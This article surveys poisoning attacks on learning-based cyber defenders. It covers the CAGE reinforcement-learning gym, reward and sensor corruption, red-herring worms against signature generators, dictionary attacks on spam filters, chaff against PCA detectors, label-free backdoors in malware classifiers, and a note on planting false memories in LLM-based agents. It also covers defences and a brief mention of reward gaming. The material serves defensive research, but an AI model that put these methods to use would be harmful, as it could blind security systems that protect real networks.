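# Poisoning attacks on learning-based cyber defenders: corrupted data, rewards, models and policies

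## Learning defenders and where an attacker can reach them

A learning-based cyber defender is a security system that makes decisions using a model fitted to data, whereas older systems follow rules that programmers wrote. It may sort e-mail, flag malicious files, or decide when to wipe a machine that an intruder has taken over. Security teams want such systems because attackers change their methods faster than people can rewrite rules. But anyone who can influence the data can influence what the defender does later. An attack that changes what a system learns is called a poisoning attack.

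Most of the older research concerns detectors, which sort traffic, files or messages into classes such as "malicious" and "benign". Their operators retrain them from time to time on newly collected examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to this setting, against worm signature generators in 2006 and spam filters in 2008 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

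Reinforcement-learning agents go beyond raising alarms and act on the network, cleaning or rebuilding machines. They learn which actions are good by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Because trial and error could disrupt a working network, researchers train these agents in simulators called cyber gyms.

The newest defenders are built on large language models. They read alerts and logs as text, recommend or carry out responses, and keep a written memory of past incidents to consult during new ones. The model's parameters may never change after deployment, in which case whatever the agent learns on the job is stored as text in a database.

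### A worked example: CAGE Challenge 2

The easiest way to learn the vocabulary of reinforcement learning is through a standard example from the field. The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges are public competitions to build a defender for a simulated network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, in which the network supports a factory. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets: a user subnet with five machines, an enterprise subnet with three servers and the defender's own host, and an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts each episode with full control ("root access") of one user machine, from which the defender cannot evict it, and tries to reach the operational server.

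The *state* is the true condition of the network at a given moment, including which machines the attacker has reached and what privileges it has on each. The defender sees only an *observation*, which in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) is a string of 52 bits, four for each host. An attack can be under way without showing up in those bits.

At each time step the defender picks one *action*. It can sleep, monitor the whole network, or take one of 11 actions on a particular host: analyse it, place one of eight kinds of decoy on it, remove an intruder from it, or restore it. With 13 hosts, that makes 145 possible actions. Remove works only while the attacker has ordinary user access. Once the attacker has root access, the defender can get rid of it only with Restore, which returns the machine to a clean condition. The attacker's step from user access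 to root never fails in this simulation, so the defender has little time to use Remove, the less disruptive option.

After every step the simulator calculates a *reward*. Kiely and colleagues publish the formula, which in slightly plainer notation is:

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

H is the number of hosts on which the attacker has root access, and the formula subtracts one for the foothold that the defender cannot remove. S is the number of servers on which the attacker has root access. B is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server, an action called Impact. If the attacker controls the foothold, two more user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender restores some other machine, the step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The best possible score is zero. One successful Impact lowers the score as much as ten Restores,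 or as leaving a user machine under the attacker's control for a hundred steps.

Kiely and colleagues ran 16 of the 18 submitted defenders for 1,000 episodes in each test condition. One of the strongest scored between −14.0 and −13.5 over 100 steps against "B-line", a scripted attacker that knows the layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Under these weights, that loss is less than one and a half times the penalty for a single Impact.

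The *discount factor* sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. Bates and colleagues set it at 0.99, so each step of delay multiplies a penalty by 0.99, and a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) represent it as a probability distribution over the available actions. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted total reward the defender can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards.

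Suppose an alert on an enterprise server shows that someone has broken in, but the defender cannot tell whether the intruder has root access yet. Let p be the probability that it does. Restore loses 1 point and removes the intruder either way, so its Q-value is −1. Remove loses nothing if the intruder has only user access. If the intruder has root, Remove fails, the defender loses a point for the server on that step, and it has to restore the server on the next step, for a discounted penalty of 0.99. Remove therefore has a Q-value of −1.99p, assuming that the attacker does nothing else in the meantime, which favors the defender. The defender should try Remove first if p is below about one half, where the two Q-values are equal, and go straight to Restore if p is higher.

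The defender estimates these values from experience. It compares its prediction with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next observation, then shifts the prediction a little towards that sum. Some algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from random samples of it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the basis of many CAGE entries, instead learns from a batch of recent experience and then discards the batch.

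### One alert, from sensor to training update

The path of that server alert through the system shows where an attacker could interfere. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, describe a learning defender as a feedback loop in which it senses the system's condition, decides what to do, and acts, which changes what it senses next. They single out the observations, rewards and action commands as targets. An attacker could also target the data stored between training rounds.

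The alert starts as an event at a sensor and reaches the defender as a change in the server's four bits. An attacker who controls the sensor, or the log that carries its output, can suppress the change or fake one elsewhere. In the example above, false evidence that raises the defender's estimate of p from 0.2 to 0.6 makes it choose Restore instead of Remove. An attacker who does this often enough on healthy machines can take a network out of service one machine at a time.

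If the defender is a detector that retrains, the event also needs a label. The label may come from an analyst who closes the ticket as a false alarm, another security product's verdict, or a user who marks a message as spam. The detector treats all of these labels as correct. An attacker who can create accounts and mark messages can therefore supply labels without breaking into any system.

An attacker can alter the reinforcement-learning agent's command on its way to the network. The defender then learns from the results of the altered command as if they came from the action it chose, such as Restore. Huang and colleagues note that few studies had examined this kind of attack.

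An attacker can also corrupt the reward, for example by raising the recorded penalty for Restore from 1 point to 3. The Q-value of Restore then falls to −3, that of Remove falls to −3.97p, and the value of p at which the defender should switch from Remove to Restore rises from one half to about 0.76. The defender will now try Remove first on servers that the intruder very probably controls already, and every failed attempt gives the intruder another step. Because the observations are all genuine, someone who checked only the sensors would find nothing wrong. The simulator computes the reward from the true state. A live network has no record of that state, so a defender that kept learning there would have to estimate H and S from its sensors, and a false reading could corrupt the reward as well.

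A defender with a replay buffer then stores each step of the episode as a record of the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. An attacker with write access to the buffer can later alter any of the four. For DQN, Bates and colleagues used a buffer of 200,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes of 100 steps, and trained on 32 records after every four steps. If each round of training draws a single batch, an average record is used eight times before newer records replace it. In a buffer this large, a handful of altered records will make up a tiny share of any sample, so an attacker needs to alter many records, or to alter ones from situations where the defender has little other experience.

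The training update turns this material into new parameters, the numbers that define the policy. An attacker who can write to the parameter file or the training software can change the policy without tampering with the earlier stages. They can also plant a backdoor, a learned response that stays hidden until a chosen pattern appears in the input.

In a cyber gym, the defender gains this experience against a simulated attacker. CAGE Challenge 2 supplies three scripted attackers: B-line; Meander, which explores each subnet methodically without knowing the layout; and Sleep, which does nothing, to test whether the defender can recognise a quiet network. Kiely and colleagues found that the defenders' strategy varied with the attacker they faced. Some of the strongest entries trained a separate policy for each opponent and added a selector to choose between them. Whoever supplies the training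 opponent therefore has considerable influence over what the defender learns, even if every observation and reward is accurate.

For a defender built on a language model, the equivalent of a training update may be a note in its memory, such as a note that an alert came from a scheduled backup and needs no action. If an attacker can write a false note, or cause the agent to write one, the agent will retrieve it when a similar alert arrives.

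### Poisoning and evasion

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues distinguished *causative* attacks, which influence the learning process, from *exploratory* attacks, which leave the learned model unchanged and search for inputs it handles wrongly. Today these are usually called poisoning and evasion. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during training, through the system's data, labels, parameters or code, and evasion as an attack after deployment, through modified inputs.

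The stages are easy to tell apart for a spam filter that is trained once and then frozen. A spammer can evade the trained filter by misspelling "lottery" to get one message past it. Poisoning happens earlier, when a spammer gets hundreds of lottery messages into the training set labelled as legitimate mail, after which anyone's lottery message may get through.

When a defender keeps learning, the same attack can be both evasion and poisoning. A forged sensor reading that misleads the current policy is evasion, but if the system later trains on that reading, it is also poisoning, even if the attacker did not intend it. Evasion ends when the false inputs stop, while a poisoned defender keeps making the mistake on clean inputs until someone retrains or repairs it. Backdoors are harder to classify because the damage persists in the model but appears only when the trigger is present. Vassilev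 and colleagues accordingly say that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, though they add that control of the source code can also be used to plant a backdoor.

A defender can look for evasion by inspecting each input as it arrives, but poisoning may have happened months earlier, in data that nobody kept.

### Goals, knowledge, access and budget

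A claim that an attack "works" means little without a description of the attacker. Barreno and colleagues used two further distinctions alongside causative and exploratory. One concerns the damage: an *integrity* attack gets hostile activity past the defender, and an *availability* attack causes so many errors that the defender, or the system it protects, becomes useless. The other concerns scope, since an attack may be *targeted* at particular cases or *indiscriminate*. Applied to poisoned defenders, the combinations look like this:

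| | Integrity: attacks get through | Availability: false alarms and disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The defender ignores intrusions on one server, or one family of malware | The defender keeps restoring one healthy server |
| Indiscriminate | The detector misses intrusions of many sorts | The detector flags so much normal traffic that staff switch it off |

A defender poisoned to ignore one server may still score almost perfectly in every general test, so experiments that measure only the average loss of performance can miss the attack. They are better at detecting obvious attacks, such as poisoning that makes the defender flood staff with alarms, which the staff will notice quickly anyway.

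The NIST taxonomy of 2025 keeps integrity and availability and adds privacy, meaning attacks that extract information about the training data or the model. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems: control of training data, the model, test data and source code; access to the model through queries; and a limit on whether the attacker can choose labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker can add or alter examples, but someone else labels them correctly. A criminal who uploads files to a malware-scanning service is roughly in this position. Vassilev and colleagues also separate *data poisoning*, which inserts or modifies training examples, from *model poisoning*, which changes the model itself. They find model poisoning mostly where several parties train a model jointly by sending updates to a central server, and in supply chains, where a supplier can add malicious code.

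The scheme fits a detector better than it fits an agent in a network. Vassilev and colleagues include reinforcement learning among the types of learning they cover, but their list of capabilities refers to labels, and a CAGE defender has none. The reward is the nearest equivalent, but only a loose one, because a label applies to one example, while a changed reward also alters the value of the actions that led up to it. The training opponent has no obvious place in the list either.

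An attacker's knowledge is separate from its access. NIST defines a *white-box* attacker as one who knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, and a *black-box* attacker as one who knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Grey-box cases fall in between, such as an attacker who has data resembling the victim's and can train a surrogate, a stand-in model to practise on. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and defend white-box experiments as a test against the worst possible opponent. Both points are reasonable, but while a white-box experiment can show that a defender can fail, the experimenter still has to show that a real intruder could find out enough to make it fail.

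For a detector, the attacker's budget is usually the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls. For a reinforcement-learning agent, it is the share of time steps the attacker can alter, sometimes with a cap on how much each value may change. These percentages can mislead. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE agents for 2.5 million steps, so a rate of 1 per cent means 25,000 altered steps. That takes little effort for an attacker inside the training software, but a great deal for one who must produce each false reading by interacting with a real machine.

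### Bad rewards without an attacker

A defender can also learn the wrong thing without an attacker. The NIST taxonomy explicitly excludes failures caused by flaws in design or implementation. In principle, the distinction is clear, because a reward attacker changes the score that the designers intended the learner to receive, while a badly designed reward reaches the learner exactly as specified. An agent that games its reward scores well under such a poor specification without doing the job.

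The CAGE reward formula penalises only root access, so an intruder who stays on a server indefinitely with user access does not reduce the defender's reward. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately created a similar gap. They added database, front-end and authentication servers to the network, left them out of the reward, and noted that the trained policy then has no direct incentive to protect them.

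Ordinary software bugs can look even more like an attack. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) examined the original CAGE Challenge 2 simulator and found that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and that on some hosts the defender's observations failed to register a break-in. An attacker trying to corrupt the defender's rewards and observations would have aimed for much the same result. Bates and colleagues later used MiniCAGE, the repaired and faster version of the simulator. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits the scoring of a later challenge.

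With the bugs fixed, the choice of reward still changes the defender a great deal. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents on the standard CAGE reward and 25 on a much simpler one, which gives a point whenever the attacker is still confined to the user subnet and no machines are compromised. Over 100-step episodes, the agents trained on the standard reward almost never allowed an Impact, which that reward penalises most heavily (0.03 per episode against 0.28). But they left the attacker with privileged access to enterprise hosts far more often (an average of 21.8 per episode against 1.3). Bates and colleagues prefer the simpler reward, which also gave a slightly lower average number of compromised machines (1.29 against 1.41). In the worst 5 per cent of cases, though, the standard reward did better in this simulator, with 2.0 compromised machines against 3.1, so the case for the simpler reward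 is less one-sided than their general recommendation suggests.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with a defender. The agents trained with the standard reward left enterprise hosts under an intruder's control, but an investigator who found a deployed agent doing the same might well suspect that someone had altered the penalty for losing them. To check, the investigator would need a record of the rewards the agent received in training and would have to compare them with rewards recomputed from the published formula.

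## Poisoned training data in spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors

Most attackers cannot edit a detector's training set, but they can send data to whoever runs the detector and wait for it to be included in the next round of training. A spammer can send mail, a worm can attack machines that researchers leave exposed to catch worms, and anyone can upload a file to a malware-scanning service. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe this in terms of file permissions, where the attacker can "append" to the training data but cannot "write" over existing data.

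Poisoning by appending is usually clean-label, since the attacker controls the contents of the message or file but not its label. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) lets the attacker put anything in the body of an e-mail but assumes that the victim will always label it as spam, because it is spam. Poisoning can still work when every example is correctly labelled, because the detector learns which features go with which class and the attacker chooses the features in the examples they supply.

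### Worm signatures

A worm signature is a pattern that firewalls use to recognise and block a worm. Worms can spread faster than people can write signatures, so researchers built systems that learn them automatically. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) attacked one called Polygraph. In the paper's setting, a slow but accurate monitor watches a few machines and adds any traffic that compromises them to a "suspicious" pool, which Polygraph compares with a pool of innocent traffic. The simplest kind of Polygraph signature consists of every string of bytes that all the suspicious samples share. A firewall blocks only traffic that contains all of these strings.

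Polygraph finds the bytes that exploit the vulnerable program, which a worm's author must leave intact even when scrambling most of the other code. Newsome and colleagues defeated it by adding bytes that do nothing. Suppose every copy of the worm at first carries the same 400 useless strings, so Polygraph puts all 400 in the signature. The worm then drops one string, and firewalls that require all 400 let it through until the monitor catches a new copy and Polygraph publishes a signature with 399. The worm then drops another, and the cycle repeats for 400 rounds. In this attack, which Newsome and colleagues call *dropped red herring*, every sample in the suspicious pool is a real worm with the correct label.

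In a simulated outbreak, a worm scanned internet addresses at random to find a million vulnerable machines, while a monitor watched 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses. Such a worm infects about 1,000 machines for every copy the monitor catches. The signature learner, Polygraph, distributed each new signature instantly. Without red herrings, it needed five copies to produce a correct signature, by which time the worm had infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5 per cent of those vulnerable. With 400 red herrings, it needed 400 copies, and the worm infected 330,000 machines.

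The infected share in this model is 1 − e^(−400/1000), so it depends on the ratio of red herrings to monitored addresses. Monitoring 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000 would reduce the share to about 4 per cent. But an attacker can add red herrings far more easily than a defender can add monitored addresses. The 400 strings fitted into 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway. A real network would also lose time distributing each signature.

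To drop strings at the right moment, the worm has to find out when a new signature takes effect. A second version avoids this by including each useless string in each copy with probability p. If there are α strings and the learner has seen s copies, about αp^s strings will have appeared in all of them by chance, and a new copy is caught only if it contains all of those strings. The expected share of copies that escape is therefore 1 − p^(αp^s). With α = 400, p = 0.995 and s = 100, about 242 useless strings remain in the signature, and a new copy contains them all with probability 0.30, so 70 per cent of copies escape. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real exploit against a web server. With the same settings, Hamsa, a later system that stops adding strings once a signature rarely matches innocent traffic, missed only 5 per cent of copies.

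Polygraph can also use a Bayes classifier, which weights each string by how much more often it appears in suspicious traffic than in innocent traffic, then multiplies the weights. Red herrings do not work against it, because it sets its alarm threshold from the innocent pool. Newsome and colleagues devised a *correlated outlier* attack, which gives the worm strings that also appear in some legitimate traffic. Suppose ten strings appear together in 5 per cent of ordinary requests, and each copy of the worm carries a random three of them. Each string then appears in 30 per cent of worm samples and 5 per cent of innocent ones, for a weight of 6. An innocent request with all ten strings scores 6^10, while the worm scores 6^3 times the weight of its exploit bytes. The innocent request therefore scores higher than the worm unless the exploit bytes appear in fewer than about one in 280,000 ordinary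 requests.

No threshold can then separate the worm from legitimate requests. The operator must either block 5 per cent of legitimate requests or let every copy of the worm through, and catching more copies does not help. Newsome and colleagues supported this attack with calculations but, as Nelson and colleagues later pointed out, did not try it on a real system.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, describe an attack whose sole aim is to block legitimate traffic. In an allergy attack, the attacker tricks the signature generator into writing rules that match this traffic, so that the network's own defences cause a denial of service. According to Nelson and colleagues, the target was Autograph, a system that looks for common patterns in traffic from machines that behave suspiciously. The attacker's machine first behaves in a way that Autograph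 flags as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. The attacker in effect controls the label, because Autograph treats everything from a flagged machine as suspicious. A monitor that labels traffic as hostile only when it detects a program being exploited would avoid this mistake, but it slows the server down considerably.

One safeguard is to test each new signature against a recording of normal traffic and reject any that match. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this check fails whenever normal traffic has certain properties that are common in practice, and they built two attacks that it cannot stop. Polygraph proposed using an old recording so that the worm would not be in it. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that such a recording may lack content that has since become common, and that an attacker who plans far enough ahead can get chosen strings into it before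 having a vulnerability to exploit.

Newsome and colleagues thought the more promising defense was to run the vulnerable program, watch the attack, and build the signature only from the bytes that mattered to the attack. This makes useless strings much less likely to enter the signature. The drawback is that every monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software, while a system that only compares bytes can run at the edge of the network.

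### A spam filter that hides real mail

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it suggests spam. If a training set has N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and a word appears in n_S of the first and n_H of the second, its raw score is:

score = (N_H × n_S) / (N_H × n_S + N_S × n_H)

SpamBayes moves the scores of words that were rare in its training data towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message. By default, it classifies a message as spam if the combined score is above 0.9, as legitimate if the score is 0.15 or less, and as "unsure" in between.

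In the *dictionary attack* that Nelson and colleagues designed, the attacker sends messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim labels them as spam, which raises the score of every word in them. For example, in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, the word "turbine" has a raw score of 0.09 if it appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. A more common word such as "meeting", which appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore does most damage to legitimate mail with a specialised vocabulary, which may be the mail a business needs most.

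Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the e-mails of the energy company Enron. When 101 attack messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups made up 1 per cent of the training set, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

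The attack is larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests, because each message is as long as a dictionary. At 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. A limit on message length might have stopped the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought that an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this.

A *focused attack* needs far fewer words. A company that wants a customer's filter to block a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000 and assumed the attacker correctly guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message. The filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16 per cent of the original training mail, but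 300 out of 5,000 is 6 per cent. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time.

Their main defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), filters the training data by measuring the harm each message does. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the suspect message included, and compares the results on 50 others. It repeats this with five different samples. On average, adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, whereas adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught every dictionary message in the test without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The small training set helps because one suspect message has far more influence among 21 than among thousands.

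RONI could not detect the focused attack. The attack's messages target an e-mail that has not arrived yet, so they may not worsen the filter's results on the 50 test messages. Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds after each round of training, reasoning that the dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. No legitimate mail was then classified as spam, but even at 1 per cent poisoning almost all the real spam was labelled "unsure", so the user had to sort it by hand.

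### Dragging an average

Many intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like without human labels and flag anything too far from it. The detector that Kloft and Laskov analyse represents each web request as a point in space. It accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance of the mean of previously accepted points, then updates the mean to include it. The detector's own decisions therefore serve as labels, and an attacker can get a point labelled "normal" by keeping it just within that distance.

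The attacker chooses an exploit that lies outside the boundary, then sends harmless requests that lie just inside it, on the side nearest the exploit. Each request pulls the mean slightly toward the exploit, and the boundary moves with the mean, so the next request can lie slightly further out. The attacker repeats this until the boundary encloses the exploit.

How many requests this takes depends on how much history the detector keeps. If it started with n points and keeps everything, the mean becomes harder to move as points accumulate, because the i-th malicious point shifts it by only about 1/(n+i) of a radius. Kloft and Laskov add up these steps and show that after i points the total shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. To move the mean by D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with distance. If the detector instead keeps its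 effective sample size fixed at n, each point moves the mean by 1/n of a radius however long the attack has been going on, and the attacker needs only nD points. With n = 1,000, the two cases compare as follows:

| Shift, in radii | Points needed, all history kept | Points needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

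A detector that keeps all its past data, though apparently safer, adapts too slowly to be useful, because normal traffic changes and the detector gives equal weight to traffic from years ago. Kloft and Laskov also tested a window in which each new point replaces the stored point most similar to it. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of malicious points, although this rule might be expected to preserve variety and so resist the attack.

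The first row of the table matters most in practice. When Kloft and Laskov measured 20 classes of real web exploits against normal traffic from a research institute, the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 of a radius outside the boundary. At such short distances, keeping all the history barely slows the attacker. In a test with 250 training points and the window that replaces the most similar point, an attacker who controlled all incoming traffic needed to overwrite at most 35 per cent of the training points, or about 88 requests.

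But attackers rarely control all the traffic. Suppose they supply a share ν of the incoming points and legitimate users supply the rest. The attacker's points push the mean outwards, and the legitimate points pull it back more strongly the further it moves. The two effects balance at a shift of ν/(1 − ν) radii, so an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic cannot move the mean by more than about 0.05 of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. For the 20 exploit classes, the attacker needed to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. In a simulation with an exploit whose theoretical threshold was 15.2 per cent, the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

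Kloft and Laskov observe that such a large share would be very hard to obtain on a popular website. It would be much easier on an internal service that receives a few hundred requests a day, and intruders already inside a network are often interested in such services.

The cap on the shift depends on the detector continuing to accept legitimate points. As the boundary moves, some of these points fall outside it, set off false alarms and stop pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov base a safeguard on these false alarms. The detector holds new data for perhaps a day and estimates its false-alarm rate before training on the data. If the rate exceeds a limit, which they set at 0.5 per cent for a detector that normally ran at 0.1 per cent, the detector reloads a safe earlier version and stops updating. The safeguard needs a set of requests known to be legitimate, and an attacker might trigger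 it deliberately to stop the detector adapting to changes in the network.

All these figures assume an attacker who knows the detector's current state exactly. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that someone who can listen to a server's traffic sees roughly the data that the detector trains on. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extends poisoning to a more complex kind of classifier. It calls knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and suggests that an attacker could instead use a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples for three other common detectors, which would let an operator compare them before choosing one.

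### Making a flood look normal

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors the total traffic on every link of an internet backbone. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the combination of links along which traffic varies most, the second accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, an American research backbone, four components captured most of the variance. The detector subtracts the traffic these components explain and raises an alarm if the square of the remainder is too large.

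The attacker wants to send a flood of traffic across the network, from one entry point to one exit, without setting off the alarm. Beforehand, the attacker sends junk traffic, known as chaff, along the same route in irregular bursts. A steady stream would have little effect because the detector subtracts average traffic before applying PCA. Bursts add variance, which PCA's components capture, so one component tilts towards the attacker's route. The detector then treats much of the flood as normal variation.

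Suppose, as a simplified case, that the detector uses one component and a flood of 100 units lies at 80 degrees to it. The remainder is 100 × sin 80°, or about 98, and its square is about 9,700. If chaff tilts the component to within 20 degrees of the flood, the remainder falls to about 34 and its square to about 1,170. With an alarm threshold of 2,000, the detector would have caught the flood before the poisoning but would miss it afterwards.

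Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers with different amounts of information. The least informed sends chaff at random times. The second watches traffic on the link where it enters the network and sends chaff only when that link is already busy, making the peaks higher. The best informed knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method. Even the other two have to control customers or a router at the entry point, which is much more access than a spammer needs.

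The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged as an anomaly. A sudden burst of chaff may therefore never reach the training data. In the *Boiling Frog* attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week, so that each new model tolerates slightly more than the last. Rubinstein and colleagues found that this attack raised the share of missed floods as high as the one-week attacks did, using far less chaff but taking longer. Under the one-week attacks, moderate amounts of chaff brought the detector close to random guessing.

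Their replacement, ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, which are estimates that a minority of extreme values cannot move far. It looks for the directions with the largest *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the readings from their own median, instead of the largest variance. For example, the seven readings 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 on a link have a variance of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker adds 30 units of chaff to each of the two busiest readings, the variance jumps to 211, while the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more extreme values, because the remainders in the real traffic had longer tails than the original method assumed.

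On the Abilene data, ANTIDOTE rejected more of the contaminated training data and limited the attacker's success on nearly all routes through the network. Without an attack, it performed almost as well as the original detector, which matters because an operator has to run the detector every day and may never face a poisoning attack. But a median is reliable only while most of the readings are genuine, so an attacker who adds chaff more than half the time is harder to resist.

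### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Chaff and dictionary spam change how a detector treats everyone's traffic or mail, which gives the operator a chance to notice. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a malware classifier wants it to keep working normally except on files that carry a trigger. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed how to plant such a backdoor without controlling any labels in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Outsiders can contribute files to the crowdsourced threat feeds that security companies often use to train their classifiers.

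The attacker takes harmless programs, alters a few properties that the classifier measures, and submits them. The programs still work and are still harmless, so an honest analyst labels them benign. The classifier learns from them that the altered properties indicate a safe file. The attacker later gives malware the same properties, and the classifier lets it through.

This can work with few files if the attacker uses a rare combination of properties. Suppose a combination occurs in only ten files in a training set, five malicious and five benign, so it does not help the classifier distinguish the two. If the attacker submits 500 harmless files with that combination, 505 of the 510 files that have it are now benign, and the combination becomes strong statistical evidence that a file is benign. A combination that already occurred in thousands of files would require far more poisoned files.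 However, 500 new files that share a very rare combination may stand out to anyone who examines the data.

The attacker therefore has to choose properties that influence the classifier and give them values that do not look odd. Severi and colleagues did this with explanation methods, which are designed to show people which features drive a model's decisions. The approach does not depend on a particular type of model, and it worked on several types, with Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. They also built a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without breaking it. Changing a few bytes can stop a program from running, a problem that researchers who poison image classifiers do not face when they alter a few pixels.

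Filters such as RONI are poorly suited to finding these files because a successful backdoor does little or no harm on ordinary test data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reported that all the backdoor attacks known at the time left a statistical trace, and used robust statistics to find and remove the poisoned examples. Its experiments used images, however. When Severi and colleagues tried defences for malware classifiers, they found it hard to block the attack completely, especially when the poisoned files resembled legitimate ones.

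A defender can look for a trigger that works for any malware by searching for a pattern that makes many unrelated malicious files look safe. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found earlier backdoors of this kind to be detectable and introduced a selective one that protects only the attacker's own malware. The classifier still flags other malicious files that carry the trigger, so a search that tests candidate triggers on a general collection of malware is likely to miss it. The selective version also suits a criminal better, because a general one would protect competitors' malware too.

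## False sensor readings and flipped rewards: experiments on a network defender

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) tested two ways of poisoning a reinforcement-learning defender while it trained on a small virtual network. One attack altered the defender's rewards, and the other altered its sensor readings.

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller tells the switches how to handle traffic. An automated defender can therefore read the state of the whole network from the controller and cut off a machine with a single command. Han and colleagues built their network in an emulator, which runs virtual machines and links on ordinary computers, and managed it with a widely used open-source controller.

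The network has 32 nodes in four subnets, and 48 links. The intruder starts with three nodes, numbered 1.5, 2.7 and 3.6 (the first digit gives the subnet), and tries to reach a critical server at node 3.8. The defender sees 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). At each step it can isolate and patch one node, reconnect one node, migrate the critical server to node 3.9 or 4.5, or do nothing. Its reward depends on whether the server is safe, how many nodes can still reach it and how many the intruder has taken. Migrating the server lowers the reward, and so does an invalid action such as isolating a node twice.

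Han and colleagues trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and an asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learner. DDQN is a variant of DQN that uses one neural network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, to correct DQN's tendency to overestimate values. It also replays experiences more often when its predictions fit them poorly. A3C directly learns the probability of taking each action and estimates how good each state is, while several copies explore in parallel.

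Without poisoning, DDQN learned to isolate four nodes, which left 21 nodes uncompromised and able to reach the server. A3C isolated a slightly different set of four and preserved 20.

### Flipping the sign of rewards

The first attack changes a reward of, say, 0.6 into −0.6. To choose which rewards to flip, the attacker uses the quantity that DDQN tries to minimise in training, called the loss:

loss = e², where e = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

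Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the best action in s′. Flipping the reward changes the prediction error e to e − 2r. If r is 0.6 and e is −0.3, the flip changes e to −1.5 and raises the loss from 0.09 to 2.25.

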